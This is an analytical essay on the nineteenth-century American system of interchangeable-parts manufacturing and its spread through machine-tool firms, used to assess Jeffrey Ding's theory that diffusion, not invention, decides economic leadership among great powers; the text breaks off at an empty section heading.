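# The American system of manufactures as a case of technology diffusion, and what it implies for US–China competition in AI

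## What was the American system of manufactures, and how did it spread?

In the nineteenth century, US manufacturers learned to build guns, and later sewing machines, bicycles and cars, from parts so nearly alike that each would fit any product of the same model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this history to argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across firms and industries, decides which great power leads. He also draws a lesson from it for US–China competition in AI.

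Ding's argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. These technologies keep improving, firms in many industries use them, and they prompt further inventions in those industries. The case here is the American system of manufactures, a method of making products from interchangeable parts using sequences of special-purpose machines and gauges. The machines were mostly machine tools, which are powered machines that cut or shape metal or wood, such as lathes and milling machines.

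### How interchangeable parts replaced hand fitting

The lock of a musket is the mechanism that fires it. When the soldier pulls the trigger, a catch called the sear slips out of a notch in a pivoting piece called the tumbler, and a spring throws the hammer forward. These parts have awkward shapes and must move smoothly against one another. After finishing an order for 10,000 muskets, Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, wrote that "a good musket is a complicated engine and difficult to make" (quoted in the Eli Whitney Museum's *Arms Production at the Whitney Armory*).

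Traditional gunmakers fitted parts by eye and hand. The master worked from a model and calipers and judged the fit himself, as Bohn (2005) describes in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*. A smith forged each part roughly to shape, and a filer cut it down until it worked with the parts around it. At the federal armory in Springfield, Massachusetts, workers used up 104 files for every 100 muskets in 1809, 60 of them on the locks. Because the filer shaped each part for one particular lock, no two locks were the same. Workers stamped identifying marks on the parts to keep each set together, and the National Park Service's *Making Guns* describes such marks on the lock of an 1816-model musket. Anyone who broke a part needed a gunsmith to fit the new one.

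Under the American system, a part had to fit a common standard, whichever gun lock it went into. Armorers began by choosing one finished gun as the model and expecting every part made in the factory to fit it. By itself, this rule allowed loose parts. The American Precision Museum points out in *Tool of the Month* that a shaft will pass through any hole if the maker leaves the shaft narrow enough or the hole wide enough.

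Gauges set tighter limits on the size of parts. Bohn treats the go/no-go gauge as the system's characteristic instrument of control. It has two openings, set at the largest and smallest acceptable sizes. A good part enters the larger opening but not the smaller, so an inspector can use the gauge without knowing how a lock works.

Workers made parts to the same dimensions repeatedly by holding each one in a jig or fixture, a device that fixes the positions of part and tool. A drilling jig accepts the part in only one position and guides the drill through holes in the jig, so each hole comes out in the same place and at the same angle on every part. A filing jig holds a lock plate between steel guides, and the filer can cut no farther than their edges. But the guides wore down with use, and the parts' dimensions then began to vary again.

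The armories also broke the work into many small operations. An 1825 report listed 195 for a Springfield musket, from three for the sear to 24 for the barrel. The trigger took five. Workers forged it by hand, trimmed it with water power, filed it by hand, polished it with water power and hardened it by hand. Over the next two decades machine tools took over much of the filing, each set up for a particular cut. The most important was the milling machine, which removes metal with a rotating toothed cutter. John Hall, who ran a rifle works at the other federal armory, at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, claimed that one boy tending three or four of his milling machines did more work, and more accurate work, than ten men with files. Hall was praising his own invention, but machines also saved a great deal of labour on wooden stocks. A stock took fourteen hours of labour when Springfield began making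 muskets. By the Civil War a line of machines descended from Thomas Blanchard's lathe, which copied the irregular shape of a model stock, made fourteen stocks an hour.

Inspectors then gauged the parts, and assemblers put the guns together. The amount of fitting needed at assembly varied, so claims about who first achieved interchangeability depend on how much fitting the definition allows. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Malone, Raber and colleagues, 1989), a history of the Springfield Armory, distinguishes several grades of interchangeability. At one time lock parts were alike enough for workers to harden them before fitting, but each lock still needed final adjustment. Later, assemblers searched a batch for parts that fit well together. In the strictest sense, any part fits any gun without selection. Most Springfield weapons still required some hand work until the M1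 rifle of the Second World War.

### The armories and the War Department

French gunmakers had pursued interchangeable parts a century before Hall. In the 1720s the armourer Guillaume Deschamps made 660 locks that inspectors judged interchangeable, according to Smithurst's *The Development, Technology and Application of Mechanised Manufacture to the Enfield Pattern 1853 Rifle*. The method required extensive hand filing, and the inspector general of artillery rejected it as superfluous, impractical and expensive. General Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval revived the goal of uniform weapons in the 1760s, and the gunmaker Honoré Blanc, working under him, developed a way to make interchangeable musket locks. Thomas Jefferson, then the American representative in Paris, wrote home about Blanc's work in 1785. Support in France weakened after the Revolution, but French officers who had joined the United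 States Army continued to argue for interchangeable parts there.

The War Department paid for the American attempt, as Trebat (2025) describes in *Money, the market, and the military origins of the American System*. The department built the armories at Springfield and Harpers Ferry and advanced money to private gunmakers. In 1813 it ordered 20,000 pistols from Simeon North, a Connecticut contractor, with parts that would fit any pistol in the lot. It expected contractors to share their inventions with the national armories royalty-free, and it encouraged manufacturers of every kind to visit the armories and make drawings of the machines. Mechanics therefore had trouble keeping their ideas to themselves, and few of the crucial machines were patented.

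Interchangeability came slowly, and some of the famous early successes did not happen. Malone and colleagues found no primary source for the popular story that Whitney assembled ten locks from a random pile of parts in front of the Secretary of War, and the parts of Whitney locks tested in one collection did not interchange. North's 1813 order later shrank to about 1,150 pistols, and the only document on his success is ambiguous, though he seems to have built the first milling machine around 1816. The evidence for Hall's rifles is better. In 1987 a curator and a Yale professor found that a breech block from a Hall rifle made at Harpers Ferry in 1838 would interchange with one North had made in 1832. That is a single pair of parts, and Malone and colleagues call for many more such tests, but they conclude that Hall and North achieved interchangeability about twenty years before Springfield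 did in 1849.

The new methods did not make guns cheaper. Trebat argues that the War Department wanted weapons that were easy to repair and accepted the expense. Malone and colleagues agree about the expense but doubt that easy repair was the main goal, since arsenals and armories, not soldiers in the field, mended most small arms until after the First World War. They think the officers closest to production cared more about controlling quality. On either account, a private firm that watched its costs had little reason to copy the Springfield Armory's methods before the Civil War.

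Manufacturers outside the armories also used interchangeable parts. By 1809 the Connecticut clockmaker Eli Terry was using gauges and special-purpose machines to make 3,000 wooden clocks a year from interchangeable parts, when Springfield was making 9,000 muskets. In Manchester, James Nasmyth began building machine tools with interchangeable parts in 1836. Gun parts were harder to make because they had to be accurate to a hundredth of an inch, compared with a tenth for clock parts, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2023). Trebat's claim that nearly all the basic machines came from the arms industry is therefore more convincing for precise metalwork than for interchangeable production in general.

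In the mid-1850s Parliament sent a party that included prominent engineers to inspect American factories, and Trebat traces the system's name to their report. The visitors thought American engineering machinery was on the whole behind England's, but they were impressed by "the adaptation of special apparatus to a single operation". The British government bought Blanchard-type machines for making gunstocks from the Ames Manufacturing Company, a few miles from Springfield, and installed them in its armory at Enfield.

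### How machine-tool firms carried the methods to other industries

*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) is the classic account of what happened next. Guns and sewing machines have different uses, but their manufacturers all had to turn, drill, mill and grind small metal parts to tight tolerances. Rosenberg called this similarity "technological convergence". A machine-tool firm could solve a cutting problem for one customer and sell the solution to others, whose own problems then led to further machines. New industries could therefore start with tools and skills that older industries had already paid to develop.

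Such firms needed a large market. Joseph R. Brown, a clockmaker in Providence, Rhode Island, tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but found too few buyers (Thomson 2010, *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*). Until about 1840, most American machine builders made many kinds of machinery for nearby customers because freight was expensive. Railways cut that cost, and builders began to concentrate on a narrow range of machines.

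Brown's later firm, Brown and Sharpe, shows how convergence worked. In 1861 the Providence Tool Company won a contract for a large number of muskets, which required a great deal of drilling. Twist drills were a bottleneck because workers still filed their spiral grooves by hand. The Science Museum Group's *Brown and Sharpe first universal milling machine* describes this process as laborious and expensive. Providence Tool's superintendent, Frederick Howe, asked Brown for help.

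Brown's answer was the universal milling machine. Its gears turned the blank drill on its axis while the table carried it past the cutter, which left a spiral groove, as the American Precision Museum's *Machine of the Month* explains. The machine could make many other shapes as well, and Grace's Guide's *Brown and Sharpe* credits Brown with seeing that wider use from the start. He sold the first one to the Providence Tool Company on 14 March 1862. By 1868 his firm's catalogue carried 68 testimonials and references for the machine. Later buyers used it to make typewriters, cash registers, calculating machines, farm implements, bicycles and automobiles. Hardly any of these industries existed when Howe went to Brown about his drills.

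Brown and Sharpe's records also give a rough measure of the spread. The firm shipped an average of 54 machine tools of all kinds a year in the 1860s, 288 in the 1880s and 904 in the 1890s. Thomson also identified 106 prominent workers at the firm and found that almost 70 per cent left for other companies, 91 companies in all. Eleven workers went into making cars and tractors.

Sewing machine manufacturing was the first large consumer industry to draw on the gunmakers' methods. Inventors had patented the first American machine only in 1846, yet by 1860 the industry was larger than firearms in output and employment. Wheeler and Wilson, one of the leading makers, hired mechanics from the arms industry, and Willcox and Gibbs had Brown and Sharpe make all its machines. That work led to new machine tools. In the mid-1870s Henry Leland, who ran Brown and Sharpe's sewing-machine department, persuaded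 Brown to design a universal grinding machine, which finished metal surfaces more finely than a cutter could.

Bicycles came next, and some were made in sewing machine plants. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycle in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's plant in Hartford, Connecticut. Bicycles needed ball bearings, which run well only if the balls are perfectly round and identical in size, and making such balls required grinding machines. Bicycle makers also developed sheet-metal stamping and electric welding. When demand for bicycles fell after 1900, many of these firms turned to cars, and the car industry soon became the machine-tool makers' largest customer, buying 25 to 30 per cent of their output. Leland founded the Cadillac company in 1902.

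The evidence for a link between the armories and the car factories is weaker than careers like Leland's suggest. Leland had worked at Springfield during the Civil War and then at the Colt armory. Malone and colleagues point out that much of the case for armory influence rests on such career histories, most of them undocumented and apparently based on reminiscence. Even if a man did work at Springfield, his next employer may not have adopted its methods. Sales records and machines such as Brown's are firmer evidence, and they support Rosenberg's account of the machine-tool trade better than they support any special role for Springfield.

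### How late some famous firms were

The order in which industries adopted the system also doesn't show how long individual firms resisted it. The standard study is historian David Hounshell's *From the American system to mass production, 1800-1932* (1984), which Trebat uses to correct the common view that famous consumer brands led its adoption.

The McCormick company, a leading maker of harvesting machines, is one such case. The economic historian Paul David credited it with bringing interchangeable production to full practical use. But Hounshell found that its factory had almost no special-purpose machinery for decades, and he found little sign that its owners knew what the arms makers were doing. McCormick changed only in the early 1880s, when a new superintendent introduced methods he had learned in gun and sewing-machine factories.

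Singer, the best-known name in sewing machines, was just as slow. It used some of the typical machinery, but as late as the early 1880s its parts did not interchange and skilled workers still fitted them during assembly. In 1870 Singer had contracted production to the Providence Tool Company, which had ordered the first universal milling machine. Singer's managers soon ended the arrangement because they thought the work sloppy and believed a good sewing machine needed hand filing.

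Neither company suffered for it. Hounshell notes that both "sold the most expensive products in their respective industries" and relied on marketing to sell them. Even gunmakers relaxed the standard when they were not selling to the Army. Whitney's son, who had equipped his factory to make interchangeable military rifles in the 1840s, advertised civilian guns as "not to be subject to government inspection of gauges".

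As Singer's sales rose and its customers lived farther from the factory, hand fitting became harder to sustain. A spare part was of little use to a distant owner unless it fitted without filing. Singer therefore moved decisively towards interchangeable parts between the late 1870s and early 1880s, some thirty years after Springfield had achieved them and about half a century after Hall and North.

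## How does Ding use the case to argue that diffusion matters more than invention?

Delays like Singer's are central to Ding's theory. He argues that a general-purpose technology does little for a country's productivity until firms in many industries have learned to use it. The country whose firms learn fastest pulls ahead, even if the inventors lived elsewhere.

In a podcast interview for ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that his book tries to explain how technology gave Britain the economic lead, if technology drove its rise. He does not offer an overarching explanation of why Britain became a great power. He treats the American case the same way and does not try to work out how much immigration, natural resources or labour relations also contributed.

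### Leading sectors and diffusion

Ding disputes the theory that new industries drive a country's economic growth. The political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson developed influential versions of it. In outline, a country's inventors make a breakthrough, and its firms have the resulting industry, called the leading sector, largely to themselves while demand is growing fastest. The sector's monopoly profits, and the business it brings to other firms, lift the whole economy. Growth slows as the industry matures, so the early years matter most. Modelski and Thompson describe the leader's monopoly on innovation as "fairly extreme".

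Policymakers have often reasoned this way. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) recalls American fears in the 1980s that Japan would become the leading economy by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors.

Ding argues that the large gains from a technology come late, because engineers first have to adapt it to each industry, managers have to reorganise their factories around it, and workers have to learn new skills. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) drew contrasting predictions from the two theories for 1870–1914.

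| | If leading sectors decide | If diffusion decides |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthroughs, so before 1914 | Before 1914 for machine tools, later for newer technologies |
| Where the winner's edge lies | Inventing first and exporting the new products | Using machine tools across many industries |
| Where productivity grows | Mainly in steel, chemicals, electrical equipment and cars | Across the many industries linked to interchangeable parts |
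| Which institutions help | Research universities and industrial laboratories | Schools and societies that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers |

Ding uses process tracing. He works out what evidence each mechanism should have left at every step between the inventions and the change of economic leader, then looks for it. The period should suit the leading-sector theory, because inventors produced one breakthrough after another, Germany and the United States built new science-based industries, and Britain lost its lead. If the theory fails here, that counts more heavily against it than a failure in a less favourable case would.

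Ding first had to establish which country overtook Britain. He studies economic power transitions, in which one great power overtakes another as the most productive large economy. By that measure the United States overtook Britain and Germany did not. Between 1871 and 1911, American output per worker rose from 90 to 118 per cent of the British level, while Germany's rose from about 60 to 76 per cent. Scholars looking for the causes of the First World War have concentrated on Germany, whose total output did pass Britain's, but an explanation that fits Germany best does not explain this transition.

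The date when the United States overtook Britain is less certain. Ding concedes that Britain may have kept its lead in total factor productivity, which compares output with both the labour and the capital used to produce it, until the First World War. The United States was at a little over 90 per cent of the British level around 1910 and nearly 10 per cent ahead by 1920. Ding puts more weight on the other indicators because estimates of the capital stock in this period are poor.

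Ding took his candidate technologies from earlier scholarship. He tests steel, chemicals, electrical equipment and cars as leading sectors. His candidate general-purpose technologies are interchangeable manufacture, electrification, the internal combustion engine and "chemicalization", the spread of chemical processes through other industries. The two lists overlap, but a historian of leading sectors measures the firms that made electrical equipment, while Ding looks at the factories that installed it.

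Ding counts machine tools as a general-purpose technology, but scholars who look for large, fast-growing industries pass over them because the trade was small. The 409 machine-tool firms produced about $31.5 million worth of goods in 1914, compared with about $503 million for American car makers. Some economists say machine tools fall just short of being a general-purpose technology because manufacturers were their main users. Ding replies that mechanisation also changed farming and other work outside the factory.

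### When the new technologies paid off

Electricity is the general-purpose technology that economists cite most often, and it took decades to change how factories worked. In the early 1880s, most factories drove all their machines from a single steam engine or water wheel through shafts and belts. The first owners to install electric power replaced the engine or wheel with a motor but kept the shafts, which all had to turn even when only a few machines were in use. Around the turn of the century, new factories began to use a separate motor for each group of machines.

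The larger gain came with "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and extend a plant without rehanging the shafts. Unit drive required machine tools built to take motors, and utilities that sold cheap power. Engineers also argued for years over whether it was worth the trouble, and it became widespread only in the 1920s.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 55 per cent in 1919. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to growth in American output per person in the 1920s, nearly half the total. He put its average contribution over 1899–1929 at 0.56 points.

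The most impressive figure in support of the leading-sector theory comes from chemicals. In 1913 Germany made more than 85 per cent of the world's dyestuffs, some 140,000 tons. Ding doesn't dispute this dominance, but he argues that dyes were a narrow product and that the wider benefits of chemistry came later, through industries such as glass, food processing and oil refining.

In the 1920s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took up the idea of breaking every chemical process into "unit operations", such as condensing and crystallising, that recur from one industry to another. This helped chemical methods to spread, much as machine-tool firms had helped metalworking methods to spread. The German chemical industry kept growing quickly long after its supposed peak. Its output rose 2.4 times between 1895 and 1913 and 2.6 times between 1935 and 1951.

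The car came later still. The United States had just 8,000 cars in 1900, and Ford installed its moving assembly line only in 1913.

By contrast, machine tools were already mature. The turret lathe dates from 1845 and Brown's universal milling machine from the early 1860s, and later makers mostly refined such designs and found new customers for them. Ding cites Thomson's estimate that the number of potential machine-tool users rose from 95,000 workers in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. Because it counts potential users, the estimate is a better guide to the size of the market than to the number of machines in use. McCormick's late conversion also fits the timetable, since it came during the decades when America was catching up with Britain.

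Timing alone does not rule out every leading sector. Steel fits the leading-sector theory's timeline, so Ding has to answer that case on other grounds. Henry Bessemer's 1856 converter made bulk steel production possible, and by the early 1890s both Germany and the United States were making more steel than Britain.

### Who invented and who adopted

If leading sectors decided the outcome, the United States should have been first with most of the inventions in them. On one well-known list, American firms account for 45 per cent of all major innovations between 1850 and 1914. Ding kept only the innovations in his four leading sectors, which left 29. American and British firms each introduced six of these, and German firms introduced nine. The count is small and gives every innovation equal weight, so it can't rank the countries with much confidence, but it doesn't suggest an American monopoly.

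The countries differed much more in how they used the inventions. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. By 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which came second. Britain demonstrated the first practical steam turbine in 1884 but fell behind in electrification. In 1892 the British electrical engineers' institution complained that the country was backward in applying a science to which it had contributed so much.

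Export figures also count against the idea that monopoly profits drove American growth. German firms supplied about half of the world's exports of electrical products, although American industry made more use of electricity. The United States earned only 8 per cent of its national income from foreign trade in 1913, compared with 26 per cent in Britain. The American economy depended so heavily on its home market that profits from selling new products abroad could not have driven its growth.

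Ding argues that total steel tonnage is misleading because Germany's lead in output reflected specialisation more than superior technique. British firms had moved towards open-hearth steel, which was better and more expensive, and in 1890 they made about four times as much of it as German firms. German producers specialised in cheap steel from the Thomas process and sold much of it abroad at dumping prices. British firms bought some of this steel, improved it and exported it again. Neither Germany nor the United States had been the sole source of the main steelmaking innovations. Ding still gives steel a role in the American case, because a new high-speed steel for cutting tools helped machine tools spread.

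British machine tools were better than American ones throughout the period, and German firms built better machinery in some fields. Yet in 1907 American manufacturers had more than twice the machine intensity of their British and German rivals (the German figure is for 1909). Ding calculated this from data that Timmer, Veenstra and Woltjer assembled for *The Yankees of Europe* (2016).

Machine intensity here means the horsepower applied to drive a country's industrial machinery, divided by the hours its workers put in. The measure does not distinguish a milling machine from any other powered machine, so it is only indirect evidence for the spread of interchangeable manufacture. It also does not measure how well workers used the machines. Timmer and colleagues found that by 1936 most of the gap in labour productivity between American and German manufacturing came from German firms using modern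 techniques less efficiently, rather than from a difference in the techniques themselves.

Britain's slow adoption of particular American machines bears more directly on Ding's subject, diffusion. American armories had relied on the milling machine for decades before it came into wide use in England with the bicycle boom of the 1890s. In 1913 half of Britain's imports of American machinery went to industries that used interchangeable methods. British engineers had known about the American approach since their tours of the 1850s, so a lack of information can't explain the delay.

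### How widely productivity grew

Ding's third test uses the growth of total factor productivity. Economists calculate it by taking the growth of output and subtracting the part that growth in capital and labour can account for:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose output grows by 4 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 2 per cent, and capital earns 30 per cent of income. Capital then accounts for 0.9 points of the growth and labour for 1.4. The remaining 1.7 points are growth in total factor productivity. Better technology contributes to this remainder, but so do better organisation and errors in measuring the other items.

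*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) estimates how much each of 38 American industries contributed to productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. It multiplies each industry's productivity growth by its share of the economy, so a large industry that improved modestly could contribute more than a small one that improved dramatically. One aim was to test the economist Robert Gordon's claim that a few "great inventions" drove American growth. These inventions fall into four groups: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and communications and entertainment.

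Ding takes his main figure from the version that Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer published in 2019, in which the great inventions accounted for 29 per cent of American total factor productivity growth in 1899–1909 and the rest of the economy for the other 71 per cent. The great inventions match Ding's leading sectors only roughly, since they include communications and leave out steel. Even so, the figure counts seriously against the view that a few new industries drove American growth before the First World War.

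The later figures also fit Ding's timetable. Bakker and colleagues estimate that the great inventions contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year in 1899–1909 and just over 0.8 in 1929–41. Industries such as construction, farming and food were sometimes important too.

Ding recognises that broad growth does not prove his theory. Favourable conditions across the economy could raise productivity in every industry at once, and so could many unrelated improvements, such as one in baking and another in printing. Bakker and colleagues themselves credit an American system of innovation that let new firms and methods displace old ones, which does not require a single central technology. Ding therefore has to connect the growth to machine tools in particular.

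Ding uses sales and patent records as part of his evidence that different industries used the same kinds of machines, so an improvement made for one could be useful to others. Within about five years of the universal milling machine's invention, Brown and Sharpe had sold it to 31 other machine-tool makers and to 27 firms whose products ranged from ammunition to jewellery. Generic lathes, which suited many uses, accounted for a third of lathe patents in 1816–65 and 60 per cent in 1900–21.

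This is good evidence that industries shared a technology, but it doesn't measure how much their productivity rose as a result. Ding notes that the industries using machine tools were a minority of manufacturing, and that manufacturing produced less than a quarter of national income, which limited how large the direct effect could be. He argues that the benefits spread further through the products these industries made. Better metalworking improved railway equipment, for example, and helped manufacturers build the mechanical reapers that transformed harvesting.

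### Training ordinary engineers

British firms could buy American machines but made less use of them. Ding attributes this to skill infrastructure, his term for the schools, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. Until 1870 American mechanical engineers learned through informal apprenticeships, and a shortage of skilled machinists had held back the spread of machine tools for decades.

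The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and the mechanical arts. The number of American engineering schools rose from six that year to 126 in 1917. Technical high schools and local institutes, such as the Free Institute of Industrial Science in Worcester, Massachusetts, also provided technical training. The country had fewer than half as many machinists as blacksmiths in 1870, but nearly twice as many by 1910.

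Engineering societies helped these people learn from one another. Mechanical engineers founded a national society in 1880, and the older Franklin Institute in Philadelphia helped develop and publish manufacturing specifications, notably for screw threads. When firms cut threads to a common standard, one firm's machines and components could work with another's equipment. No single firm had much reason to pay to develop such a standard, because its competitors would share the benefit, so the societies did the work.

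Ding compares the United States with Britain by their numbers of engineers. In 1906 the United States had 14,130 engineering students, about ten times as many as Britain. That count leaves out British apprentices, and British engineers still took pride in learning on the job. Ding does not think Americans were simply better educated. Years of schooling per worker grew at almost the same rate in the two countries between 1870 and 1929, and in 1913 the average Briton of working age had more years of primary and secondary schooling.

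Germany and the United States differed in the kind of technical training they offered. German training was more theoretical, which served the dye industry well, and German universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research in 1890. But they did not teach chemists engineering, and German chemical firms kept chemists and mechanical engineers strictly apart. American universities trained chemical engineers to do both jobs, although American chemists were well behind in research. Ding argues that this explains how a country could lead in a science and still be slower to apply it across its industries.

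The strongest quantitative support for Ding's argument comes from a study of American counties by the economists Maloney and Caicedo. Counties with more engineers per person in 1880 were more industrialised decades later. The number of engineers had a stronger effect on income than on patenting, so they inferred that engineers contributed more by helping firms adopt technology than by inventing it. Ding's theory depends on this distinction, but the study compares places within the United States and can't show why the country as a whole passed Britain.

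### Britain and Japan

Ding also tests the theory on two other periods. In the British Industrial Revolution, he gives more weight to the gradual spread of iron machinery, which a large pool of skilled mechanics made possible, than to early profits from cotton. In the late twentieth century, no economic power transition took place, although Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990 and its firms dominated production of important electronic goods. American firms spread computers more widely through the economy, helped by a larger supply of software and computer engineers, and in the 1990s Japan stopped catching up in productivity.

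## Does economic history support Ding's reading?

The economists Stephen Broadberry and Douglas Irwin estimated in 2004 that American manufacturing workers were about twice as productive as British ones throughout the years from 1840 to 1900, as Trebat reports in *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America*. If the spread of machine tools carried the United States past Britain, that lead should have grown as the tools spread. American income per head passed Britain's only around 1905.

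These dates pose two problems for Ding's reading. The Springfield Armory did not make interchangeable muskets until 1849, so the American system can't have created a manufacturing lead that already existed in 1840. And the lead did not grow in the 1880s and 1890s, when machine tools were spreading quickly.

### How a constant lead could still matter

A country can hold a steady lead in manufacturing productivity and still produce less per worker overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that British workers in every sector produce 100 units a year each. American workers produce 200 each in manufacturing but only 70 in the rest of the economy, which is mostly farming and services. If a fifth of Americans work in manufacturing, the American average is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 70 = 96, just below Britain's 100.

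| Invented case | Americans in manufacturing | Output per manufacturing worker | Output per other worker | American average (Britain = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 200 | 70 | 96 |
| Manufacturing grows | 30% | 200 | 70 | 109 |
| Farms and services improve | 20% | 200 | 80 | 104 |

If nothing else changes, the United States stays at 96 no matter how long its factories remain twice as productive as Britain's. It overtakes Britain if more of its people move into manufacturing or it catches up in the rest of the economy.

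Ding reproduces the economic historian Paul Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, on which the United States rose from 44 per cent of the British level in 1880 to 110 per cent in 1913. If American output per manufacturing worker stayed at about twice the British figure, most of that rise must have come from a larger share of Americans working in manufacturing. The index and the productivity figures are rough estimates by different scholars, but the rise is too large to be explained by rounding.

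Ding can therefore reply that the American system let manufacturing expand without losing its productivity lead over Britain. British factories were improving too, so American factories had to keep improving to stay twice as productive, and they did so while taking on many new workers. This is a more modest claim than the one he makes. Machine tools may have helped a productive sector grow, but that doesn't explain what had made the sector productive by 1840.

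Services are harder to fit into Ding's account. Ding acknowledges in a footnote that Broadberry stresses American gains in services. Better metalworking improved the railways, and typewriters and cash registers may have helped offices and shops, but Ding does not estimate how much of the gain came from such equipment.

Some accounts give a smaller American productivity lead in 1870, which machine tools could have widened later. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of the British economy* (2022) puts the lead at 50 per cent in that year and 100 per cent by the eve of the First World War. But the first figure covers industry and the second only manufacturing. Industry usually includes mining, construction and utilities too, so a 50 per cent lead across industry is compatible with a 100 per cent lead in manufacturing. The apparent widening may come largely from the change of category.

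### Resources, wages, markets and the Army

Manufacturing could also have grown for reasons that had little to do with engineers. In the explanation most economic historians favour, land was so plentiful that factory owners had to pay high wages to keep workers from farming. The owners bought machines to save labour, even ones that wasted wood or fuel, because both were cheap. They could then make standard goods in long runs because the home market was large and incomes were less unequal than in Europe.

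Works in Progress relies on this explanation and concludes that Britain could not have competed. In 1913 the United States was the world's largest producer of coal, iron ore, copper, petroleum, natural gas and phosphate. British firms paid more for materials and less for skilled workers, so machines designed for American conditions were often unprofitable in Britain.

Cotton spinning is the best-studied example. By 1913 American mills had 90 per cent of their spindles on the newer ring frames, compared with 25 per cent in Britain, where most spinners still worked the older mules. The economic historian Tim Leunig found that British firms installed rings where they were profitable, whereas earlier historians had blamed conservative owners for the slow adoption. He also found that Lancashire's mule spinners were 10 per cent more productive than New England's ring spinners. If British metalworking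 firms also chose American machine tools only where they were profitable, a larger supply of engineers would not have led them to adopt more.

Prices shaped American choices too. *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom 2025) describes how Americans came to prefer high-pressure steam engines, which burned more fuel than low-pressure engines but cost less to buy. Firewood was cheap in most of the country and capital was expensive. Skill also mattered. In the 1820s only a few American shops could machine the large cylinder of a 24-horsepower low-pressure engine, while most could make the smaller cylinder of a high-pressure one.

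Trebat thinks the standard explanation fails for the American system. His main evidence comes from the economic historian Alexander Field, who found that British manufacturers used more machinery per worker than American ones in 1860. If high wages had driven Americans to mechanise, they should have used more than the British. The mass market also came too late, since Americans had invented most of the system's basic machines by 1850, when their population was still smaller than Britain's. Incomes may not have been so equal either. By one estimate, the richest tenth of Americans held 70 per cent of the country's wealth in 1800, compared with 84 per cent in Britain.

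These are good objections to a theory of invention, but Ding's subject is the spread of the machines after 1870. Trebat himself accepts that markets had to grow before makers of consumer durables could adopt the armories' methods more fully. Demand also seems to have mattered in Britain, where firms widely adopted the milling machine once the bicycle boom gave them a use for it.

Field's finding unexpectedly gives Ding some support. American manufacturers had less machinery per worker than British ones in 1860 and more than twice the horsepower per hour worked in 1907. The two measures differ, but Ding's theory predicts a reversal between those dates. However, Broadberry and Irwin's productivity ratio hardly moved over most of the same period. Either the extra machinery raised output per worker less than Ding supposes, or American factories would have lost ground without it.

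Much of America's growth also came from investment and a growing workforce. Rosenbloom cites estimates that between three quarters and four fifths of nineteenth-century growth in output per head came from additional labour and capital per person, and the rest from greater efficiency. But he warns that this method can understate technology's contribution. When a new machine makes investment more worthwhile, firms buy more machines, and the resulting growth is counted as coming from capital. Ding could fairly attribute part of that growth to machine tools.

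Ding tests only rival accounts of how technology produced the American lead, one of which credits military demand. He answers that small arms always made up less than 0.3 per cent of American industry's value added between 1850 and 1940. He also cites the historian Donald Hoke, who studied makers of clocks, axes, typewriters and watches and found that public money was not vital to their use of the American system.

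The figure for small arms rules out the idea that gun sales sustained the economy, but it is not evidence against Trebat's argument that the War Department paid to develop machines that other industries later bought. Hoke's cases are stronger evidence against that argument, although clock parts did not need to be as accurate as gun parts. Ding's better point is that military money can explain where the machines came from, but not why American civilian firms went on to use them more than British firms did.

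Ding also questions whether giant corporations were responsible. He says that mass producers accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth, and that firms making goods to order or in batches produced a third of manufacturing's added value between 1899 and 1909. These figures weaken the case for big business, but also the link between American growth and long runs of identical products. Batch producers bought lathes and milling machines too, so machine tools may have spread across American industry more than the full system of interchangeable parts did.

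Ding doesn't directly test whether the size of the home market explains American industrialisation. His best evidence on the question is Maloney and Caicedo's study, which links engineers to later industrialisation in American counties. Those counties all sold into one national market behind the same tariff, so the size of that market can't explain why some industrialised more than others, though local resources could.

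### Did machine tools reach far enough?

Ding's theory applies to general-purpose technologies, so his reading depends on machine tools being one. In 1998, the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors classed the nineteenth-century machine-tool industry as only a "near" case, because use of the tools was confined to manufacturing.

Ding replies that mechanisation also changed farming, but this counts uses of a technology's products as uses of the technology itself. Farmers used reapers that had been made with milling machines, but they didn't use the milling machines themselves. By this looser standard, steel would also be a general-purpose technology, since farmers, builders and railways all used things made from it, yet Ding leaves it off his list. To show how widely machine tools had spread by 1930, he cites an inventory of nearly 1.4 million metalworking machines in 20 industries.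 Those industries may all be branches of metalworking, since comparable inventories from the period list only branches of that industry.

Ding could accept Lipsey's label and keep most of his historical account. A technology that many manufacturing industries share can still raise productivity across them, and *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* would then be right about machine tools for a narrower reason. But the label matters when he generalises, because if a "near" general-purpose technology was enough to change which economy led, he has to specify how close to general-purpose a technology must be and which other technologies should have had the same effect.

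### Similar machines, different output

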